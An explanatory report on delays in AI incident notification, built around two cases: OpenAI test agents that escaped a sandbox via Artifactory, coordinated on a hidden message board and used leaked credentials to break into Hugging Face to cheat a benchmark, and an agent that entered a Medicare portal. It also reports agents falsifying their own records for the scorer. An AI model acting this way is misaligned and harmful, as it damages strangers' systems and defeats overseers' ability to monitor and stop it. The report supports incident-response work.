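# How long AI developers take to warn others about a dangerous AI system

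## Who needs to be told, and when the clock starts

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI systems, test them in-house and sell access to them. Many of these systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites, running programs and using online services for hours with little human supervision. An agent can go beyond the limits its developer set, or a user can direct it to do harm. The developer then often has facts that someone outside the company needs, such as the address of the server the agent entered or the wording that got it to drop its safety rules. Until the outsider has those facts, the weakness stays unfixed, logs that would show what happened may expire, and other companies may keep running systems with the same fault.

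An engineer who reads the records of an overnight test and sees that an agent has got into a stranger's server must work out whom to warn and how quickly. She will start with escalation, which means passing the warning to someone with the authority and means to act on it. Inside the company, that may be a head of security who can stop the test. The right people to warn outside the company depend on whose system is at fault and who could be harmed.

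### Four situations

The plainest case is one in which the developer's own system has harmed an outsider. The developer has a record of what its agent did, but the affected party (the person, company or agency whose systems or interests the AI system has harmed or put at risk) may well not know that anything has happened to its server. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI executive later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

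A developer may also find a flaw in another company's system, for example while comparing a competitor's model with its own. Only the competitor can fix the flaw, but it may not know about it. If nobody has been hurt yet, nothing forces the developer to report the flaw quickly, and the two companies compete for the same customers.

Some flaws, called universal flaws, affect many developers' systems at once. The usual example is a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets several companies' models to break their safety rules. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Whoever discovers a universal flaw therefore has to tell each developer separately, and any developer they overlook may never hear of it.

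In the remaining situation, the system may work as its maker intended while a person misuses it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an invented case in which journalists reveal that political operatives have been using a company's model to destabilise a small country, while other agents built on the same model search for American chip designs. The company cuts the number of requests that most customers may send per hour and tells its customers, the relevant government agencies and its industry partners. The list does not mention the targeted government or the chip companies. The journalists' story may have reached the government anyway, but the omission is easy to make because a developer already has its customers' email addresses and has to look for the victims.

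### What each recipient can do with a warning

Only the affected party can change the passwords on its own server, close the entry point and search its own logs for anything missing from the developer's records. It also knows what the exposed data meant and whose it was. A developer that tried to do this work itself would have to enter the server again.

The developer of an AI system controls how it behaves and who may use it. O'Brien and colleagues list five measures a developer can take: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, filtering its output or removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. All five depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, it mostly can't enforce these restrictions, and warning the people who run the copies may do more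 good than warning the developer.

Other developers can test their own models for the same flaw and check their own accounts for whoever misused the system. Outsiders can't do either, because the models and account records are private.

Authorities can compare reports from many companies, open criminal investigations, and warn organisations that the developer cannot identify. But they may be the wrong people to fix a security flaw in someone's server quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes three tasks in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange that lets everyone learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, that gives the authority oversight. Incident response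 is the work of containing damage while it is happening. The Forum adds that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, so a developer can report to a regulator on time and still leave the affected party exposed.

Public notice lets people stop relying on a faulty system or take precautions, and it lets independent researchers check the developer's account. But attackers read public notices too. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated reports of software faults, warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that announcing a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers an advantage. This is a reason to tell the people who can fix the problem before telling the public, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the affected party.

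### Flaw, near miss, incident, vulnerability

How urgent a warning is, and whether any rule requires one, depends on what has happened so far. For example, an agent might pay a building firm's invoices under a rule that a clerk must first approve any payment above £1,000. If the word "urgent" on an invoice sometimes leads the agent to skip the clerk, the agent has a flaw, meaning conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. If the agent queues £40,000 for a fraudster and the clerk happens to spot the payment before it goes out, the firm has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the money leaves the account, the firm has had an incident, a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

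"Vulnerability" is an older term from software security. CERT/CC defines it much as Longpre and colleagues define a flaw, except that the policy involved must be a security policy. A vulnerability is typically a mistake in ordinary code. For example, if the firm's payment server accepts any request marked "approved" without checking who marked it, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it, but no such line causes the agent's susceptibility to the word "urgent".

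Definitions of "incident" vary, which affects what a company must report. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "AI incident" only for events that cause actual harm and calls those with only potential harm "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, though it notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A company with a duty to report "incidents" would have to report the queued £40,000 under the wider definition but not under the OECD's. Longpre and colleagues also count policy violations as incidents, so if the firm's own rule had forbidden the agent to queue such a payment at all, the clerk's lucky catch would be an incident as well.

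Whether near misses should be reported depends partly on who receives the report. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude many of them from mandatory reporting, for fear that authorities would be overwhelmed by minor cases, and leave them to voluntary exchange. In August 2026, a group of technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a confidential scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Interviewed about it in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. The two views are compatible, since a confidential exchange can take in many small reports that a regulator could not use.

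### The model from software security, and where it fails

Over some thirty years, software companies have made coordinated disclosure their standard practice for reporting vulnerabilities. The finder privately tells the maker of the faulty product, and the two agree when to publish. The maker checks the report, ranks it against its other work and prepares a patch. If the maker does not answer, or if many companies' products contain the same faulty component, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. The parties then publish an advisory, ideally with the patch, and the organisations that run the software install it. Many such vulnerabilities get a CVE identifier (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), a number in a public catalogue that security teams can use to check whether their own products are affected. Throughout, CERT/CC writes, the participants keep asking "Who else needs to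 know what, and when?" until the answer is nobody. They keep the vulnerability secret before publication to give the maker time to write the patch before attackers learn of it.

With an AI agent there may be no patch to wait for. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the maker may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for. Confirming the flaw is also hard. Everyone expects these models to make some mistakes, and their output is probabilistic, so a single answer is weak evidence that a flaw exists or that a repair has worked. Most users reach a model over the internet and cannot see which version is answering them, so once the developer has changed something, the person who reported a flaw can no longer reproduce it. Krell also says that when agents use access they should never have had, there is no patch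 to issue and "no vulnerability identifier to publish".

The missing identifier is the easier problem to fix. Cattell and colleagues proposed a catalogue of "Common Flaws and Exposures" modeled on the CVE list, and *Building Trust* (2024) proposed adding a neutral central body to confirm safety problems and assign the numbers. Two companies could use such a number to establish that they are talking about the same flaw, but not to learn how to repair it.

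Coordinated disclosure is also designed for attacks that might happen. Once an agent has entered a stranger's server, delaying notice to the server's owner protects nobody. CERT/CC treats signs that attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability as a strong reason to speed up. A developer that finds the intrusion in its records is a finder, because its agent discovered a weakness in somebody else's server, but it is also the party whose system broke in. If it reports only the weakness, the recipient may mistake the message for routine mail.

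### Four delays and their sum

The time between a harmful action and a useful warning falls into four stretches, each of which begins where the one before it ends.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | the AI system takes the harmful action | anyone notices the action |
| Attribution delay | someone notices the action | the developer knows which AI system caused it |
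| Decision delay | the developer knows which system caused it | the developer sends a warning |
| Intake delay | the developer sends the warning | someone who can act has read it |

Together they give the figure that matters to the affected party:

time to an effective warning = detection delay + attribution delay + decision delay + intake delay

The total delay ends when the right person has read the warning, so it excludes the time needed for the repair. It is split into parts because they have different causes. Better monitoring shortens the detection delay, but it doesn't help if a company's lawyers then spend three weeks wording an email. A staffed emergency line at the receiving end shortens the intake delay, but it can't help until the company sends a warning.

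Detection and attribution happen once, but decision and intake are repeated for every recipient. A developer that writes to the affected party on Monday and to the regulator two weeks later has two decision delays, so a single figure would leave one out. With a universal flaw, the slowest warning is the one that matters, because the last developer to hear is exposed the longest. If someone finds a flaw before it has led to any harmful action, the clock can start only at the discovery. If the finder also knows which system is at fault, nearly all of the delay is decision and intake.

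These periods can also overlap. A developer that suspects its own system may warn the affected party before it is sure, so the rest of the attribution delay no longer adds to the total. However, a warning sent this early may turn out to be wrong.

### Publication has its own clock

All four delays concern notification, which is a private warning to an affected party, another developer or an authority. Public disclosure, the publication of the incident, may come before notification or long after it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, five days before OpenAI publicly named its own models as the cause (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The draft rules for SAFE set separate deadlines for notification and disclosure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose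 tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and follow with an update on repairs within 90 days. These industry proposals don't bind anyone yet, but the engineer with the overnight records could use them to decide whom to call first.

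A reported "delay" therefore means little until you know when it starts and ends. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the break-in. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Detection and attribution took up nearly all of those ten days.

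Government documents set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) yield at least four correct figures for the delay in the Medicare case: 83 days from the break-in to OpenAI's email, at least 29 days from OpenAI's internal record of the break-in to the email, about 36 hours from the email to the first sign that anyone at the receiving agency had looked at it, and nine days from the email until the prime minister's office knew. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", he was counting from the break-in in June. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but that explains only the weeks after it spotted the activity in August.

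## Finding out that one's own system is responsible

For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but not whose agent it was. OpenAI was running the agent but did not know about the break-in. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agent was responsible and told Hugging Face the same day.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the test in closed environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, a JFrog product that supplied them with software packages. They then used leaked credentials and unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face to find help with cheating on the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI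 never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

Two documents of 26 August 2026 supply most of the detail. One is OpenAI's technical report, which includes a dated list of events. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, which studies AI systems independently of their developers, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. METR can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for when its staff learned of it.

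### What each company knew, date by date

The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's own posts.

| Date (2026) | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | No published sign that it knew anything | An internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | As before | Responders had traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue |
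| 4–6 July | As before | Artifactory had failed, agents had taken control of it, and it contained a vulnerability, which OpenAI reported to JFrog |
| 7–10 July | As before | The tests were running again; nobody had noticed that agents were back on the internet |
| 11–13 July | An intruder was in its systems (probably noticed on the 13th) | Nothing about the intrusion |
| 16 July | The intruder was an AI agent, running on an unknown model for an unknown operator | Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
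| 17 July | OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | Still nothing about its own part |
| 19 July | No change | Agents from an ExploitGym run were misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI had confirmed it publicly | Its own models had carried out the break-in |

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in

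On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, until they had a working message board. By 26 May they could also reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

Hugging Face was already involved by then. On 13 May one agent had used a Hugging Face user's leaked access token to look for a file, and on 26 May others found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that connects this activity with the July break-in, and it does not report whether the internal team saw the activity on Hugging Face. If the team did, OpenAI knew for eight weeks that its agents were using strangers' accounts on Hugging Face before it raised any such problem with the company. That would be a long decision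 delay, and any count that begins in July would omit it.

The next warning, on 27 June, did reach people whose job was to respond. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

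The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and on 6 July reported the vulnerability to JFrog. The tests restarted on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" handling the July outage. But its own responders had described the board eight days before. The failure was one of escalation, because what the responders knew did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.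 OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI warned JFrog about a day after finding a fault in JFrog's product Artifactory. The warning was quick because security teams routinely send this kind of message, which coordinated disclosure was designed for. OpenAI correctly treated the outage as a fault in Artifactory, but it did not also treat it as a fault in the agents, which had looked for a way out and would do so again.

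### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real signals from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The detection most likely happened on Monday 13 July, because the last agent action that the company later recovered is from that day. The agents had been inside since Saturday. Hugging Face lists better alerting among its repairs, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

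By 16 July the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, knew which credentials the intruder had touched, and had told law enforcement. It could see that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion and that the agent's software resembled a security research tool. It did not know which model the agent used, but considered that it might be a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) with no restrictions. The post does not mention the possibility that a developer's own test had run out of control. There was no public precedent for that on this scale.

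After reading the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI's own system was responsible for the break-in. Willison, working from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, which is probably right because the report is later and more formal.

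OpenAI began investigating after a monitoring tool detected unusual activity around Artifactory at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. Agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network, and the alert had no connection to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These matches convinced both companies that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

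In its public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on the 19th, but Hugging Face had found the break-in about six days earlier, and OpenAI had a list of leaked credentials but no explanation for them until Hugging Face answered. OpenAI was also lucky, in a way, because the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's report mentions nothing else that would have led it to look. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an explanation.

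### When the break-in began

Press reports could not agree on the length of the delay, partly because the companies were slow to publish dates. On 24 July Fortune (2026) could still report that neither had disclosed exactly when the attack took place. The fuller accounts that followed contain several possible starting points, which mark different events:

- On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and began asking each other for test material held on Hugging Face. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion here.
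- On 9 July, at 02:28, comes the first action in Hugging Face's technical timeline, a long extract of which appears in Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The log came from an outside computer that the agents were using as a base, so this action did not touch Hugging Face's own systems.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials and confirmed that they worked.
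- On 11 July, at 04:38, a Hugging Face server first gave up internal information. METR also dates the start of the attack to the 11th.

9 July is therefore the date the campaign started, and 11 July the date of the entry into Hugging Face. The company's own description supports the later date for the entry. In a passage that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the intrusion into its infrastructure lasted roughly two and a half days. The last recovered action was at 14:14 on 13 July, which is 57 hours and 36 minutes, or 2.4 days, after 04:38 on 11 July. Counting from 9 July would give more than four days.

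The "ten days" in the Tom's Hardware headline fits the period from 11 July to OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. Hugging Face was warned privately on 20 July, so the delay in notification was nine days. Counting from the first recovered action gives eleven days.

### How long each delay lasted

With 11 July as the date of the harmful action, the nine days divide as follows.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
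|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face | 13 July: Hugging Face notices (likeliest date) | about 2 days |
| Attribution | 13 July | 20 July: OpenAI links the break-in to its agents | about 7 days |
| Decision | 20 July | 20 July: OpenAI informs Hugging Face | less than a day |
| Intake | 20 July | 20 July: Hugging Face's responders have the information | less than a day |

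Attribution took about three quarters of the total time. Counting from the first recovered action on 9 July, it is still the largest part, at seven days out of eleven. The last two delays were close to zero because, unusually, OpenAI was already talking to the people who needed the answer and shared its suspicion before it had finished confirming it. A company that reached the same conclusion without already being in contact with those people would have had much more opportunity to hesitate.

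The week counts as "attribution" because detection is defined as ending when anyone notices, and here the victim noticed first. From OpenAI's side, the delay was mostly in detection, since it saw no sign of trouble for eight days after the break-in began and then needed only about a day to work out what the trouble was. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different remedies. If OpenAI had watched its agents better, it could have noticed the break-in on 11 July without Hugging Face's help. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the intruder, it could have told OpenAI on 13 July. Either would have saved most of the week, and neither depends much on a company's willingness to admit responsibility.

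### Why it took a week

OpenAI had the evidence from the start. The agents discussed their work in writing, on the message board and in their chain of thought, the text that a model produces while it works on a task. One passage that OpenAI has published reads "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". According to METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. On the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, about 60 per cent of what they posted concerned the attack, so anyone who had opened the board that day would have seen that it was under way.

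Nobody was reading it for that purpose. OpenAI monitored chains of thought, but it concentrated on the coding agents that its own staff use and mostly did not monitor research tests. It had also launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, which produced far more text than people can read. METR's investigators knew what they were looking for, but they still had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. A simple search for the names of outside companies would have been cheaper, but it would probably have produced many false alarms, because Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that researchers use every day.

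OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it had tuned its monitors on records of the same incident. An alert also may not be enough to stop a run. The alert of 27 June reached the right team, and the team understood what the agents were doing, but the run continued.

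Hugging Face had the opposite difficulty. It was studying the intruder closely but recognised nothing that tied the activity to a developer. The agents worked from an outside computer and passed their data through ordinary public websites, using real Hugging Face users' credentials. Some clues look obvious in retrospect. The software resembled a security researcher's tool, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Someone running one of those tests would have been a reasonable suspect. The evidence also included the name of OpenAI's server, but neither company has disclosed when Hugging Face found it or whether the name alone would have pointed to OpenAI.

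Hugging Face did not know which developer to ask, because none had reported a missing agent. A victim in this position would have had to write to every company that might be running such a test, without knowing who would read the message. Hugging Face was already dealing with some AI companies that week over a different problem. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It was passing this complaint on to the providers, which it does not name.

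The announcement of 16 July could have prompted companies across the industry to check their own records. Hugging Face had extracted technical traces of the intruder that other companies could have searched for, but the post did not list them. There are good reasons to withhold such details during a criminal investigation. But if the post had named the outside storage account, OpenAI could have searched for it that day. OpenAI found the account three or four days later, by another route.

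### What an identifier would have changed

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed more reliable agent attribution, meaning a dependable way to identify the system and company behind an agent's actions. With it, Hugging Face could have found an identifier in its records on 13 July and called OpenAI, which could have stopped the tests six days earlier than it did. That could also have prevented the agents from obtaining full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

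It is less clear whether an identifier would have reached Hugging Face's records. OpenAI believed that these agents could not reach the internet, so it had no obvious reason to add identifiers to their internet traffic. An identifier would help only if the developer attached it to all traffic leaving its network, including traffic that should not exist. The agents also worked through other people's computers and accounts, so an identifier on a message from OpenAI to the first of those computers might not appear on the message that computer then sent to Hugging Face.

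The agent must also be unable to remove or alter the label. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they thought the test's scorer would read them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true, since an agent may falsify one record while another stays intact, but they are a good reason to keep the label somewhere the agent cannot write to.

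An identifier is most likely to work when an agent has escaped from a test by accident, because the developer has no wish to hide the agent's origin and often does not yet know about the escape. Criminals will not label their agents, so the absence of an identifier proves nothing. Hugging Face's first guess in July was that a criminal was responsible.

Even a perfect identifier is useful only if whoever finds it can reach someone at the developer. If Hugging Face did have OpenAI's server name in its evidence before 20 July, it already held a crude identifier but lacked a way to recognise the name and a person to call about it. A public list matching developers' network addresses to a 24-hour security contact would be far less ambitious than labelling every agent, and it might have saved nearly as many days.

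### How the other affected services found out

Hugging Face was the only company whose platform the agents compromised as a whole, but they also used other people's property. Their base was a computer belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had put an application online that let anyone run code on the computer without logging in, and the agents had control of the machine by 9 July. Hugging Face recovered agent logs from this computer while fighting off the intrusion, so it knew about the computer before OpenAI knew about the break-in.

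Modal's role became public in stages. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published in late July, refers to "a third-party infrastructure provider". On 28 July, Willison (2026) quoted a statement that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, had given to Reuters. Bubna confirmed that the rogue agent had used a customer's open endpoint and added that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. OpenAI's report repeats this assurance. Neither the statement nor the report gives the date Modal first heard, names who told it, or mentions whether anyone warned the customer, so Modal's delays cannot be calculated. The first public evidence that Modal knew dates from 19 days after the agents got in.

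OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in a storage account belonging to a user of a service it calls "Organization 1". The agents had picked up the user's leaked credentials and kept data in the account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI began to preserve and remove the files soon after the alert of 19 July, but it does not say when it told the service or the user.

In an update to its public statement on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, two of them only to read data, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to "continue to notify service owners directly", so eight days after identifying its own agents as the cause, it had sent some private warnings and still had others to send. Its review was still finding new cases, which is a fair reason for some of the delay. In the update, OpenAI did not promise to tell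 the people whose passwords had leaked. They may have used the same passwords elsewhere, where they would still be at risk after a service owner closed the account.

Unlike the other companies, JFrog received a report from OpenAI before the break-in, on 6 July. Agents had first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, so the warning took ten days. OpenAI reported the fault one day after finding the compromise. It later sent JFrog the other vulnerabilities the agents had found, and the two companies worked together on the repairs.

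### A fast alert and a slow stop

After July, OpenAI rewrote its rules for alerts. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on duty cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August it was still building a system that would shut tests down automatically when nobody responds to a page.

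Detection had improved by 20 September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The comparable step had taken eight days in July. After the September alert, the automatic stop failed, and engineers took about two and a half hours to end the run.

Attribution was hardly an issue this time, because the alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring of its own training run. But the run was still going more than two hours after a person had accepted the alert. This was an improvement on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, but a much smaller one than the improvement in detection. The July agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several clusters in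 less than 13 hours, so an agent can do a lot of damage in two hours. A company in this position can also warn others while its engineers are still trying to stop the run, provided that someone has the authority to send the warning and knows where to send it.

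## Deciding to send a warning and reaching someone who can act

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of learning that its agents were responsible for the July break-in. In the Medicare case, that step took OpenAI at least 29 days, and its warning then went unread for a day and a half. Attribution took almost no time in the Medicare case, though it had taken up most of the time in July.

The incident affected Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website popular with researchers for its aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model, working as an agent in internal training and evaluation, had to find out how much the government spends per person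 on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figure, got into non-public parts of the site, read internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

On 23 November 2026, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age arranged them into a timeline with clock times, which makes this the best-documented warning of its kind.

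### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

| Australian Eastern Standard Time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has an internal record of the break-in |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the vulnerability is real |
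| 15 September | The team confirms it, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber bodies know |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the break-in public |

Detection and attribution together took about 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August. The decision to send a warning took another 29, and the email then waited 35.5 hours, or about a day and a half, for a reader:

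time to an effective warning = 54 days + 29 days + 1.5 days = 84.5 days

The news took about another seven and a half days to get from the agency's cybersecurity team to the prime minister's office, bringing the total to 92 days.

The split between the first two figures is approximate. OpenAI had its record by 12 August and may have made it earlier, in which case detection took less time and the decision took more. OpenAI dates the discovery to mid-August.

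Nearly all of the 54 days was detection delay. OpenAI found the break-in by reading its own agents' records, so whoever noticed it knew at once whose agent it was. The company started searching only after the Hugging Face case, so it was not looking for at least the first 31 days, until 20 July. It then found the break-in within about three weeks, which is fairly quick for a search through what it describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

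Services Australia had its own chance to notice the agent in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese said that the agent ran into repeated blocks on the portal and got around them. Server logs usually record repeated blocks, but nobody at the agency seems to have followed them up.

### Why some reports count 84 days

Tom's Hardware counts 84 days from the break-in to the email, one more than the 83 in the table, because of time zones. At 4am on 19 June in Canberra, it was 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Albanese and many press reports use the American date for the break-in. But the same reports use the Australian date, 10 September, for the email. In San Francisco it was 9.42am on 9 September.

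The gap is therefore 83 days in either Californian or Australian dates, and 84 only if the first date is Californian and the second Australian. The exact interval was an hour or two short of 83 full days. The 84.5 days in the sum above differ because they run until somebody read the email.

### The month before the email

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the organisations concerned. He accepted that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age.

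The explanation has some merit. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaving agents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. A security team with that many cases will want to check each one before writing to a foreign government, because a false alarm would waste the recipient's time and make the next warning less believable.

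But the size of the search explains the delay in detecting the case much better than the delay in deciding to send a warning. By 12 August, someone at OpenAI had already picked this case out of the billions of runs and written it up. The company still had to decide whether to tell the agency yet, but it needed very few facts for that, and it knew that its agent had been inside a government server.

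The extra month of checking also did little to improve the warning. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length the company's public statement of late September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Perhaps OpenAI discovered this after 10 September, or perhaps two teams used the word differently. Either way, the agency's staff first received an assurance that gave them less reason to change their passwords.

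The checking also did not save the agency much work. OpenAI recommended that the team responsible for the service investigate the vulnerability, and the agency's staff spent 14 and 15 September confirming for themselves that it existed.

Meanwhile the hole in the portal stayed open. Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", which implies that someone else could have found the same way in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The 29 days were about 70 times as long as that, though Burke's figure is rounded and fits best where attackers already know of the weakness.

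OpenAI also had a much better route into the Australian government than the one it used. Head Topics reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally told the government. By then, OpenAI's security team had had a record of the break-in for roughly three weeks. The published accounts do not establish whether Altman knew about it. If he did, he met Marles without mentioning it. If he did not, OpenAI had failed to escalate the matter internally, as it had when it restarted its tests in July. The second possibility is perhaps more worrying for other affected parties, because it would mean that news of a break-in at a government agency could stay within the security team for three weeks.

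No law set a deadline. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify. How long the decision took therefore depended on how urgent the people handling the case thought it was, and the email they eventually sent suggests that they did not think it very urgent.

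### What OpenAI wrote, and where it sent it

OpenAI's security team sent the email to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. The company wrote that it was "notifying you of a security vulnerability" found during a review of its models' activity. It said a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without an account or password, and had used this to read parts of internal files and settings, obtain a list of files, and create a small test file. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence.

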